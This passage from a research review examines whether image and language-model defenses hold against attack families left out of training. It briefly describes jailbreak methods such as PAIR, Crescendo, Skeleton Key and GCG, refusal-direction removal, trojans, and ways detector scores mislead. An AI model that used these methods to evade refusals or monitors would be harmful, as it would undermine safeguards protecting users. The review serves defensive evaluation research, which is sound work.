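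Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to L∞ changes and robustness to small rotations or shifts nearly exclude each other in the same way. An attacker who can move the strong feature can hide it among the weak ones. A classifier can ignore every position where the strong feature might be, but then it has only weak features to use, which the L∞ attacker can reverse.

Their experiments with small photographs show a less extreme pattern. A model trained on L1 attacks got 53.4% of pictures right under L∞ attacks, three quarters of the 71.0% that L∞ training achieved. Much less robustness carried over in the other direction, with a model trained on L∞ attacks getting 16.4% right under L1 attacks, a quarter of the 66.2% that L1 training achieved. An ordinary model got 0% under both. Almost no robustness carried over in either direction between L∞ attacks and rotations. The model trained on rotations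 and shifts got 0% under L∞ attacks, and the model trained on L∞ attacks got about 9% under rotations and shifts, compared with 5.9% for an ordinary model.

The toy example still shows that a defender can't assume a good enough training method would carry robustness over to every attack.

### A withheld attack that lies between trained ones

The most successful transfer in this literature comes from a short experiment on handwritten digits. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained classifiers on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. At each stage, their attack tries one step of each type and keeps the one that raises the loss most. In an appendix, they trained a model without L2 attacks and tested it on them. Its accuracy under L2 attacks was only about 2 points below the 70.2% achieved by the model trained on all three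 types.

The likely reason is geometric. The convex hull of the L1 and L∞ changes contains every mixture of the two, such as 40% of an L1 change plus 60% of an L∞ change. According to Dai and colleagues, Croce and Hein showed that a classifier provably robust to both L1 and L∞ changes is also provably robust to every L2 change up to the size of the largest L2 ball that fits inside this hull.

The digit images have 784 pixels, and Maini and colleagues used limits of 10 for L1 and 0.3 for L∞. The L1 set contains all L2 changes only up to size 0.36 (10/√784), and the L∞ set only up to 0.3. Their hull contains all L2 changes up to about 1.7 (roughly √(10 × 0.3)), and the test used L2 changes of size 2.0. Most of the changes available to the withheld attack therefore lay between changes the model had trained on, although neither trained attack came close to covering them alone. The theorem doesn't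 strictly apply here, because adversarial training gives no proof of robustness.

A separate experiment by Tramèr and Boneh fits this explanation. They trained models on two attacks and then let the attacker mix them. On small photographs, mixing L∞ and L1 changes lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing would not help the attacker against a linear classifier, because a mixed change affects the score by a weighted average of the two separate effects, which can't exceed the larger one. Rotating a picture and then adding L∞ noise doesn't average the effects in this way, and it lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on photographs and from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits.

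The 2-point result calls for caution. Maini and colleagues call the experiment exploratory, and they ran it only on digits and with one kind of search, projected gradient descent. On the same digits, a model trained only on L∞ attacks scored 68.8% against L2 attacks found by that search, but 13.6% when they used eight kinds of L2 attack. A score of about 68% under this search is therefore compatible with very little real robustness. The model trained on all three attacks still scored 67.9% against the larger set, but Maini and colleagues don't report that test for the model trained without L2.

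### Training on everything a person would miss

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to choose a source threat model broad enough to include most attacks anyone might invent. Ideally it would contain every change that people can't see. Nobody can compute that set, so they approximated it with LPIPS, which measures the distance between two pictures by running both through a neural network and comparing the network's internal activity. Perceptual adversarial training works like ordinary adversarial training, except that the attacker can make any change that keeps the LPIPS distance below a limit.

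To test the LPIPS distance against human judgment, paid participants were shown two pictures for one second each and asked whether they were the same. Across seven types of attack at three strengths, the share of people who noticed a difference correlated with the distance at 0.94.

The method did well on attacks it had not trained on. On small photographs, one version classified 64.5% of pictures correctly under warping, compared with 53.9% for a model trained on warping itself. When the attacker could choose among L∞, L2, warping and recoloring, it got 27.8% right, while the best model trained on all four got 21.4%. Its accuracy on unattacked pictures was again lower, at 71.6% compared with 84.0% for the model trained on all four.

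The advantage over L2 training is smaller than the headline results suggest, and it varies more by attack. On the 100-class photographs, the perceptually trained model scored 51.3% under warping and 45.1% under recoloring, while the L2-trained model scored 22.8% and 31.2%. But the perceptually trained model was slightly behind on L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks. Averaged over the four attacks that neither model had trained on, the perceptually trained model scored 48.6% and the L2-trained model 39.2%, a gap of about 9 points. Laidlaw and colleagues report a gap of about 15. Their averages for models trained on a single attack roughly match the individual scores only if the sum of the other four scores is divided by five instead of four.

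Much of this success may come from overlap. Dai and colleagues object that the perceptual threat model already contained a large portion of the other attacks, and Laidlaw and colleagues' own explanation supports this. They measured how far each test attack moved pictures and found that the L2 and L∞ distances varied enormously between attack types, while the LPIPS distances were similar. An L2 or L∞ limit large enough to cover warping would make training go badly, whereas a moderate LPIPS limit covers all five attacks. For the 100-class photographs, Laidlaw and colleagues also chose attack sizes that people found about equally noticeable, which tended to place the attacks at similar LPIPS distances.

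They also found that nearly every picture vulnerable to L2 attacks or warping was vulnerable to their strongest perceptual attack. This is weaker evidence of coverage, because an attack that breaks almost every picture will overlap with any other attack. The perceptual attack reduced even the best perceptually trained model to 2.4% accuracy on the 100-class photographs. The training made the model more robust to several narrower attacks, but not robust to its own threat model.

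### How far coverage explains transfer

A tighter version of the bound by Dai and colleagues makes the idea of coverage exact:

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x_1\in T(x)}\ \min_{x_2\in S(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert\Big]$$

This measure matches each image the target attacker can make to the image with the closest features that the source attacker could have made. The largest distance between matched images determines the limit on the extra risk. If every target image has a close match, the model loses little robustness. The limit is zero when the two threat models are identical, which isn't true of the limit based on variation alone.

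The distance here is between features, so two attacks that look unrelated to a person can be close for the model, and a defender can't judge coverage from a list of attack names. In the tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, the L2-trained model got 56.6% of pictures right under JPEG attacks and 41.0% under the L2 attack. The attack sizes differ, so this doesn't mean that the model was more robust to JPEG changes in general.

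The size of the training region matters as well as its shape. When Dai and colleagues kept the same type of training attack but lowered its perceptual limit from 1 to 0.5, accuracy under warping fell from 64.5% to 5.8%, because the training region no longer extended far enough. The lower limit did improve accuracy on unaltered pictures, from 71.6% to 86.6%.

But coverage can't be the whole explanation. Dai and colleagues kept the smaller limit and added variation regularization, and accuracy under warping rose from 5.8% to 44.9%. Accuracy against L∞, L2, warping and recoloring together rose from 2.1% to 24.9%, while accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by only 1.5 points. Accuracy fell by about 7 points each against L∞ and L2 attacks. The source attack covered no more than before, but making the features steadier inside the small region also made the model more robust outside it, as the theory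 would suggest.

### Where image defenses stand

Recent studies mostly support the coverage explanation. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) tests detectors adversarially trained on several attacks with one left out. It concludes that training on a wider range of attacks improves robustness to unseen ones, and that the results depend heavily on how closely the training conditions match the test. People actively try to evade deepfake detectors, so the finding extends beyond the usual image benchmarks.

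Ordinary training data can also provide coverage. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares models trained on different amounts of data. Larger datasets helped much more against drawings and other artistic versions of objects than against noise, blur and weather effects. The paper conjectures that this is because large image collections probably contain some artwork but few pictures with those distortions. Both test sets consist of fixed pictures that were not optimized against the model. If the conjecture is right, larger models and datasets may not make withheld attacks harmless, because the benefit may be limited to attacks that resemble something in the data.

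Some attacks fall outside even the broad perceptual threat model. An adversarial patch, for example, is a pattern that an attacker places on part of a picture. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people may well see it, so training on invisible changes may not protect against it. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) withholds some patches from training, then tests detectors on both familiar and unfamiliar ones.

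Accuracy against several withheld attacks at once remains low. The best model that Dai and colleagues report on small photographs was trained with both perceptual training and variation regularization. It classifies 28.8% of pictures correctly when the attacker can choose among four attacks, and 72.5% of unaltered pictures. An ordinary classifier gets almost 95% of unaltered pictures right.

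## Do language model defenses hold against jailbreak families they never saw?

Language model defenses usually hold only partly against jailbreak families left out of their training. Training a defense on some jailbreaks tends to make it more resistant to other families, but the gain can be much smaller than training on those families would produce. Altered versions of a known jailbreak are easier to stop than new families. Two defenses published in 2026 performed well against several families after training on no jailbreaks, according to their designers, so the shortfall may depend as much on how a defense works as on the attacks it faces.

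Jailbreaks are harder to compare with one another than image attacks. An experimenter can weaken or strengthen a pixel attack by changing its size limit, but a prompt has no such setting. Researchers therefore judge how new a jailbreak is largely from a description of its method.

### Altered versions of known strategies

The six strategies that Peng and colleagues tested in 2024 work in different ways. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a request until the target model complies. ReNeLLM hides the request inside another task, and Skeleton Key asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the prompt with examples of a model complying. Crescendo approaches the subject gradually over several turns, and Cipher encodes the request.

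Peng and colleagues' best defense was the input filter, which checks each prompt before the chat model receives it. They retrained it on one example of each strategy plus machine-written imitations. The requests in the training set and the two test sets didn't overlap, so the filter couldn't do well by memorizing topics. They also set its threshold to keep the refusal rate the same as before, which ruled out better results from blocking more prompts.

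Retraining cut the attack success rate (ASR) by 99.6% on new examples of the same strategies and by 93.6% on altered variants, averaged over three chat models. The share of the starting ASR that remained was about 16 times larger on the variants (6.4% versus 0.4%). Each share is relative to that test's own starting ASR, so 16 isn't the ratio of the two final rates.

Some of the variants were new combinations of techniques already in the training set. The PAIR variant added translated and misspelled words, which ReNeLLM also used. The Crescendo variant encoded the user's messages, but the training set already included encoded requests from the Cipher strategy. Because the filter was trained on every strategy, the results don't show how well it would do against a new family.

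Other defenses in the same benchmark lost more on the variants. One used regular expressions to block prompts containing particular patterns of characters. With one example per strategy, it cut the ASR on new examples more than 15-fold, but it deteriorated much more than the retrained filter when the attack changed, because an attacker can change the characters of a prompt and keep the method.

The imitations also lowered the ASR. When Peng and colleagues trained the filter only on the single observed example of each strategy, repeated many times, the average ASR over both tests was 12%. With a thousand attempted imitations per strategy, it was about 1.3%. The imitations expose the filter to attacks similar to each observed one, much as a larger size limit in image training covers more of the changes an attacker might make.

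Peng and colleagues proposed this method as an alternative to building a defense that resists every attack from the start. The developer watches for new jailbreaks and retrains the defense as soon as one appears. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this may be inadequate where a single harmful answer could do substantial damage, because an attacker has to succeed with a new strategy before the developer can retrain against it.

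### Training against one automated attack

In early 2024, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues tested new attack families in *HarmBench*. They compared 18 attack methods on 33 language models. They also trained their own model, R2D2, against a single attack and ran the other attacks on it.

The training attack was Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, which uses the model's gradients to search for text that makes a harmful answer more likely. The text it finds often looks like gibberish. The search took about 20 minutes per prompt, which was too slow to run from scratch at every training step. Mazeika and colleagues therefore kept a pool of 180 attack prompts, improved a few of them at each step and periodically replaced a fifth of the pool.

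As in adversarial training for images, attack and repair alternate. The repair uses two losses:

$$L_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big),\qquad L_{\text{toward}}=-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

Here $f_\theta(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers the attack prompt *x* with the harmful opening *t* that the attack is meant to produce. The first loss is about 2.3 when that probability is 0.9 and about 0.1 when it is 0.1. The second loss is small when the model is likely to answer with a fixed refusal. Mazeika and colleagues added ordinary instruction training to keep the model useful.

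R2D2 did very well against GCG, the attack it had trained on. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust models. R2D2 was also more robust than Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this training, against every attack in the comparison, so training on one family gave some protection against all the others tested.

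Mazeika and colleagues found that R2D2 improved robustness less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, the similar method TAP, and Stochastic Few-Shot. They suggest that developers may need to train on several diverse attacks to get robustness that generalizes.

The ranking of the models supports this. R2D2 had only the third-lowest ASR averaged over many attacks, behind the two Llama 2 models. It beat both on all three versions of GCG in the benchmark, so its average against the other attacks must have been worse than theirs. A developer comparing the three models on GCG alone would have ranked R2D2 first by a wide margin. Image classifiers under heavy L∞ training showed a similar mismatch between their score on the trained attack and their average over the others.

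R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, compared with 6.5 for a standard chat version of the same base model, so making it more robust may have reduced its general ability somewhat. These models all date from 2023 or early 2024, so their success rates are not reliable estimates for current systems.

### Adding one family at a time

*Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how AlphaSteer, a defense that Sheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, performs as the training set grows. AlphaSteer is a steering method, which means it changes the chat model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a prompt, without changing its weights. The aim is to make the model more likely to refuse harmful requests.

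Chen and colleagues trained versions of AlphaSteer on one, two, three and all six jailbreak families, and tested each version on all six. The chat model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The table gives percentage scores from StrongReject, an automated judge that rates how harmful and helpful an answer is. Lower scores are safer.

| Families in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot | Average of withheld families |
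|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 | 29.2 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 | 29.6 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 | none |

Adding a jailbreak family to training nearly eliminated the harm from that family but only slightly reduced the harm from the others. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm. Adding it to the training set lowered its score by 34 points and the scores of the four families still withheld by 1 to 3 points.

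Adding two other attack families to the training data lowered PAIR's score by 2.8 points (first row to third). Training on everything, including PAIR examples, lowered it by 30.7 points (first row to last). So the two added families produced about 9% of the improvement that training on everything produced. The same calculation gives 13% for TAP and 20% for few-shot prompts.

The averages in the last column don't show this small gain. The average rose slightly from the second row to the third, even though scores fell for all three families still withheld. It rose because GPTFuzz, one of the easier attacks to resist, moved from the withheld group to the training group. Averages over withheld families aren't comparable between rows when the set of families changes.

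The 9% isn't directly comparable with L2 training's result on withheld image attacks, which was roughly half of the possible gain. Chen and colleagues don't include an undefended model in this comparison, so we can't tell from the table how much training on the first family, GCG, had already helped against the others. The last step added PAIR and TAP together, and the two attacks are similar, so training on one might have been enough to stop both. The experiment covers one defense, one chat model and one order of adding families, and Chen and colleagues used it to motivate a competing method of their own.

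### Attacking activations instead of inputs

If no collection of jailbreaks can include the ones people haven't invented yet, a developer might try to train against the internal changes that jailbreaks cause. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested a version of this idea. Latent adversarial training alters the activations partway through the network instead of the input:

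$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The first part of the network, *h*, turns the input into activations. The attack adds the change δ that does the most damage within a size limit ε, and the rest of the network, *g*, must still give the right answer. Nobody expects a real attacker to change the activations directly, but Casper and colleagues reasoned that a failure that is hard to trigger through the input may be easier to trigger through the activations, where the network represents concepts more compactly. Some of the altered activations would never arise from a real input, so the training covers more cases than it needs to.

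Latent adversarial training complements the variation regularization that Dai and colleagues used on images, which keeps features from changing much under attack. It instead trains the rest of the network to tolerate changes in the activations. This is roughly like lowering σ, the sensitivity of the final classifier, in Dai and colleagues' bound on the extra risk.

On images, latent training clearly beat ordinary adversarial training. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier both ways and tested it on 18 attacks from the enlarged benchmark by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues. They repeated the training with many limits on perturbation size, because training on larger perturbations makes the classifier more robust but less accurate on normal pictures, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. Measured by the area under the curve of these trade-offs, the improvement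 from latent training was 68% greater than from ordinary adversarial training. Ordinary adversarial training left most versions of the classifier less robust to the withheld attacks than they had been before it.

Latent training's advantage almost disappeared on text. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize descriptions of people being injured, then tested it on passages that people had written to fool such classifiers. Latent training improved results only 1.1% more than the ordinary method did. The two methods were also more alike on text. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so the ordinary method altered the numbers that represent each word as it enters the network, which is already a kind of internal attack.

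Casper and colleagues also planted trojans, hidden triggers that make a model produce a chosen output, and checked whether later training on clean data removed them. They ran two experiments on Llama 2 7B Chat with the same trojans but different training text. Latent training did better in one, and ordinary adversarial training did better in the other. Under some settings, both methods entrenched a trojan, even though neither had trained on it. So training against one kind of failure can make a different, unseen one worse in a language model too.

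Casper and colleagues didn't test any jailbreaks, so these results provide little evidence about them. The researchers chose which layer to attack by trying several and comparing results on normal and attacked inputs. If the attacked inputs included the withheld attacks, those attacks influenced the defense and made the test somewhat easier than it looks.

A follow-up, *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025), examined how latent training changes a chat model's ability to refuse. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations, and that removing this direction makes the model comply with harmful requests. The follow-up applied this attack to three versions of Llama 2 7B: one with its standard safety training, one with additional adversarial training on word representations,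 and one with additional latent training.

To find the direction, which they write as a unit vector $\hat r$, they subtracted the model's average activation on harmless instructions from its average activation on harmful ones. They then removed the matching component from every activation *x*:

$$x' = x-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}x$$

With each model's own direction removed, the model with latent training refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests (95% confidence interval 13.7% to 20.1%), and the standard model refused 20.4% (16.9% to 23.8%). The model with adversarial training on word representations refused 38.1%. Abbas and colleagues describe the latent-trained model as notably worse than the standard one, but the intervals for those two models overlap. The gap between the latent-trained model and the one trained on word representations is much clearer.

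Latent training appears to have concentrated refusal in fewer directions. The top two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless activations in the latent-trained model, about 54% in the standard model and 49% in the third. This may explain why the latent-trained model's refusal direction did more damage to all three models than directions taken from the others. The latent-trained model resisted directions taken from the other models better, though Abbas and colleagues call the improvement marginal.

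Against the removal of a direction, an attack that the training didn't use, a method designed for unforeseen failures did worse than the older method it was meant to improve on. The attack isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense, because the attacker needs access to the model's internals.

### Training on no jailbreaks at all

Chen and colleagues applied the idea of internal attacks to jailbreaks directly. Their defense starts from plain harmful requests that the chat model already refuses, and it creates simulated jailbreaks without using any jailbreak prompts:

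1. Record the activation $h_r$ that the model produces on a harmful request it refuses.
2. Search for directions *v* that, when added at an early layer, change the model's later activations strongly and in the same way across many prompts. A penalty keeps the directions different from one another.
3. Form simulated jailbreaks, $h_r + Rv$, where *R* is a fixed strength, and favor the ones that the current defense has most trouble correcting.
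4. Train the defense on them, then search again.

The simulated jailbreaks often work. Of 512 directions, an average of 267 made the Mistral model give a harmful answer to a given request, compared with 185 for a Qwen model and 148 for a Llama model.

The defense is a small network that gives every activation a score, with higher scores for activations that lead to refusal. When the chat model runs, the defense moves the model's activations a few steps in the direction that raises the score fastest. Training makes the score almost flat around activations from harmless prompts, so that they barely move, and steep around those from simulated jailbreaks.

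Chen and colleagues report an attack success rate mostly below 5% across three chat models and the same six families that they used to test AlphaSteer. All six are withheld families here, since the defense was trained on none of them. Their explanation is that, as training went on, the simulated activations covered more of the space that real jailbreaks occupy. Coverage probably also explains much of the success of Laidlaw and colleagues' perceptual adversarial training on images. If the explanation is right, Chen and colleagues' defense should work less well against a jailbreak that changes the model's activations in a way the search doesn't find.

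*AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defense that learns which of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words, to strengthen or weaken. One version was trained on three kinds of harmful prompt: plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and GCG attacks. Three other versions were each trained on only one kind.

| Harmful prompts in training | Attacks rejected (%) | Harmless prompts accepted (%) | Over-refusal rate (%) |
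|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 96.6 | 97.7 | 10.1 |
| Plain requests only | 96.4 | 98.5 | 10.3 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.3 | 97.0 | 11.1 |
| GCG attacks only | 97.2 | 98.0 | 11.4 |

The version trained only on plain requests rejected almost the same number of attacks as the version trained on all three kinds, so jailbreak examples added very little here, whereas they made nearly all the difference for AlphaSteer. Both defenses change a chat model's internals, so whether a defense changes internals or inputs probably doesn't explain the contrast.

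One explanation is that the chat model already represents a disguised harmful request as harmful, at least in some attention heads, and *AttentionSwitch* makes the model act on that representation. A less interesting explanation is that the test attacks were easy to stop. The figures are also averages, so even with a rejection rate of 96%, one attack family could succeed quite often. Scores this high need to be checked by someone who knows the defense and designs an attack to defeat it.

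### Why does safety training miss some jailbreaks?

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt offered an influential explanation in *Jailbroken* (2023), which they call mismatched generalization. A language model learns to read many kinds of text during pretraining, including various languages and codes, but its later safety training covers fewer kinds of input. The model may then understand a request in an unusual form well enough to answer it, without having learned to refuse requests in that form. A model that learns to read more kinds of text would become vulnerable in more ways unless its safety training expanded to match.

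Translation is a simple test because it changes the form of a request but not its meaning. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports results for 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages, with no trick beyond the translation. In Yoruba, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of the prompts and Qwen2.5 7B with 74.9%. Both models could evidently answer in Yoruba but had learned little about refusing in it.

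Mismatched generalization also fits the results for R2D2, which improved most against attacks resembling the one it was trained on. It fits the results in *AttentionSwitch* less well. Training only on plain requests did not leave that defense weak against disguised ones, though it should have if defenses had to cover each form of request separately.

A model's training rewards it for both following instructions and avoiding harm, and some jailbreaks set those goals against each other without relying on an unusual form. Peng and colleagues put Skeleton Key in this group because it instructs the model to comply and attach a warning. Covering more languages and codes wouldn't obviously help against this kind of attack.

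Another possible cause is how models represent text. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied why some jailbreaks made for one model also work on another. They applied 33 strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open models. They measured a jailbreak's strength against a model as the average harmfulness of the ten answers, and counted the jailbreak as successful if the most harmful answer scored at least half of the maximum.

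They used 10,000 harmless prompts to measure how similar two models were. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the most similar activations in each model, then calculated how much the two sets overlapped. Using harmless prompts kept the measure separate from the models' refusal training.

When two models were highly similar, a jailbreak's strength against one always predicted its success against the other well. Jailbreaks also transferred readily within some less similar pairs, but not others. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

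This correlation fits both accounts, because models with similar internals may also have learned from similar data, and their safety training may have left out the same things. Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar experimentally. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and mixed in the imitator's own refusals to preserve its safety training. The imitator never trained on the other model's responses to harmful requests. Jailbreaks built against the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated.

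Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks succeed because of a more fundamental flaw in how models represent text, and not merely because safety training fails to generalize. The imitation experiment makes it less likely that shared gaps in safety data are the whole explanation. But "transfer" in their study means that one attack works on two models. They didn't train a model against some families and test it on others, so they haven't shown that representations explain why such training falls short. If many families exploit the same flaw, repairing it should help against all of them, including those nobody has tried yet. The results for *AttentionSwitch* and Chen and colleagues' method are consistent with this, but neither experiment tested it directly.

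### Distance in place of family names

Both accounts would be easier to test if researchers could measure how far a new jailbreak is from the ones in training. Family names are a crude substitute. The benchmark by Peng and colleagues puts Morse code and a Caesar cipher in the same family, but another researcher could reasonably put them in separate families.

Wang (2026), in *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, a seminar talk from May, presents a design that directly measures how far test prompts are from training prompts. Wang selects 47 prompts that have many close neighbors in WildJailbreak, a collection of more than 80,000 examples. Wang then fine-tunes a chat model to refuse jailbreaks using those prompts and tests it on 2,999 others at varied distances. Two prompts count as close if the chat model's numerical representations of them are similar, even if a person would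 not consider the prompts similar. The design covers three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

If safety training works mainly by covering particular kinds of prompts, the model should refuse less often as harmful prompts get further from the 47 training prompts. If the model has learned something general about harmful requests, its refusal rate should stay high even for distant prompts. A test on one or two withheld families can't distinguish these patterns well, because each family might happen to be close to the training prompts or far from them.

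## When does a good score on withheld attacks mislead?

Two high scores from 2026 depend on which attacks, harmless prompts and judge the researchers chose, and other reasonable choices would lower them. Both scores seem to contradict the evidence that defenses transfer only partly to withheld attacks. AdvGuard, the detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, caught 99.98% of attacks on average when its designers withheld each attack family in turn. The version of *AttentionSwitch* trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.44% of attacks, compared with 96.58% for the version also trained on jailbreaks.

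### How the two tests worked

AdvGuard screens queries before they reach a chat model to detect users trying to extract the model's hidden instructions. A classifier first checks each query by itself. AdvGuard then links the query to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough, so a user who keeps rephrasing one request creates a connected group. When the total similarity within a group is unusually high, a small neural network labels the group as an attack or as harmless. The network receives only the strength and arrangement of the links, not the words of the queries.

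In each round of the leave-one-out test, the designers trained this network on three attack families and tested it on about 2,000 groups, half from the fourth family and half harmless. The network missed about one group in a thousand from one family and none from the other three, and it raised no false alarms. The 99.98% therefore represents about one miss in 4,000 attack groups.

*AttentionSwitch* trains a defense that adjusts a fifth of a chat model's attention heads, using just 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts for each of five models. It then tests each model on 2,115 harmful prompts of nine types, including plain harmful requests. The version trained only on plain requests rejected an average of 96.1% of prompts across the other eight types. However, the five models already rejected 71.2% of all the harmful prompts without any defense, so training on plain requests cut the attack success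 rate across all nine types from 28.8% to 3.6%.

### Withheld families that resemble the trained ones

All four of AdvGuard's attack families send many versions of the same kind of request. Because the network's only input is links between similar queries, a withheld family is new to it only if its pattern of repetition is new. The test therefore shows that AdvGuard recognizes repetition from an unfamiliar source, but not how it would handle an attack that works in one query or through a series of dissimilar ones. The designers acknowledge that direct attacks can succeed in one turn and that very short sessions may escape early detection. The query classifier is meant to cover such cases, but although it caught at least 95% of attacks in one set of tests, it caught only 69% in another.

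Including close relatives of an attack in the data a detector uses can greatly raise its score on that attack. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak in a chat model's internal activity. One of them, MTK, compares each prompt with a reference bank of 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts. On Llama 3 8B, MTK caught 0.2% of the prompts from SAA, a family of attacks that add a suffix to a harmful request. After the researchers replaced 200 of the harmful reference prompts with SAA-style prompts that did not appear in the test, it caught 100%. When they used ordinary harmful prompts as the replacements, it still caught 0.2%.

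A researcher who withholds SAA by name but leaves a similar suffix attack in the training data could report a perfect score for a detector that would otherwise fail completely. The added prompts also lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%.

Much smaller overlaps can matter too. In experiments with Llama 2, Tehabsim and colleagues found that three badly formatted entries in one source dataset happened to resemble SAA prompts. Across 50 random draws, MTK separated SAA from harmless prompts better when its bank contained more of these entries (a rank correlation of 0.83).

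A good score can also mislead when the test prompts repeat one another. The published SAA prompts all contain the same underlying request with different suffixes, so 500 of them reveal little about other requests. Tehabsim and colleagues built a replacement set with 850 different requests. MTK's detection rate on Llama 2 was 11.2% on the replacement set and 11.4% on the original, so the original result was accurate, but confirming that required the replacement set.

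Six of the nine prompt types in the *AttentionSwitch* test are made by using a model's gradients to find text to add to a request, so the average counts the same basic approach six times. If the three kinds of attack (gradient attacks, human-written jailbreaks and PAIR) count equally, the version trained on plain requests still rejects 95.0%, so repetition accounts for little of its high score.

A defense may score almost as well on withheld attacks as on trained families because the two sets of attacks are similar. Researchers can check for this by grouping attacks by method before splitting them into training and withheld sets, removing requests that appear in both sets, and reporting how the score changes with distance from the nearest training prompt, as in Wang's design. If the defense stops working as the distance grows, it has learned to handle only attacks similar to those in its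 training set.

### Harmless prompts that are easy to tell apart

A defense can score well on withheld attacks by rejecting everything, including harmless prompts. In the *AttentionSwitch* experiments, one fine-tuned version of the chat model OpenChat rejected 99.95% of attacks but gave a helpful answer to only 1.2% of harmless prompts. AttentionSwitch itself accepted nearly all harmless prompts. When harmless prompts sounded alarming, such as a question about shooting a goal in football, its version trained on plain requests refused 10.3% of them, compared with 8.6% for the undefended models.

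AdvGuard's result is less reliable. In the leave-one-out test, the attack family was new, but the harmless prompts for training and testing came from the same pool. AdvGuard was also tested on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations, with all four attacks mixed in. There, 3.4% of harmless queries set off an alarm. Attacks made up about a tenth of the traffic, so roughly a quarter of the alarms were false. If one query in a thousand were an attack, the same error rates would produce about 35 false alarms for every correct one.

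The attacks in these tests may also have been easy to spot. Total similarity within a group, a much cruder measure than the neural network, caught every attack in three sets of conversations. The network mainly reduced false alarms, from 6.7% to 3.2% on WildChat and from 3.5% to zero on another of the three sets. AdvGuard also caught 100% of one family when it was withheld, but 91.1% of the same family's queries when they were mixed with a different set of harmless prompts. This is another warning sign, because a withheld test shouldn't normally be easier than an ordinary one, although the first figure counts groups and the second counts queries.

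When prompts are split at random into training and test sets, a prompt classifier can score well by learning which collection a prompt came from. If most of the harmless examples are math problems and film reviews, for instance, it may learn to recognize those and treat anything else as suspicious. A leave-one-dataset-out test removes this shortcut. The researcher trains the classifier on every collection except one, harmless collections included, and tests it on the one left out.

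The choice of harmless prompts can greatly affect a detector's measured false-alarm rate. Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's alarm threshold so that about 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, would trigger it. When they applied the same thresholds to real users' prompts from a collection called ToxicChat, MTK's false-alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. This was partly because MTK's reference bank already contained other Dolly prompts, so it scored Dolly prompts as unusually safe.

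Resetting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but MTK then caught far fewer attacks. On Llama 2, its average detection rate over twelve attack families fell to 57.0%, from the 96.5% that a developer testing only on Dolly would have seen.

Many studies avoid choosing a threshold by reporting AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch almost no attacks. MTK's AUROC for SAA on Llama 3 was 0.918, but it caught only 0.2% of the attacks at the 5% threshold. Most SAA prompts scored higher than most harmless ones, but almost none scored high enough to be flagged.

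A small change in the detection threshold can also change the detection rate sharply. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend reporting detection separately for each attack family at a stated, low false-alarm rate. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

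### Judges that make more mistakes on some families

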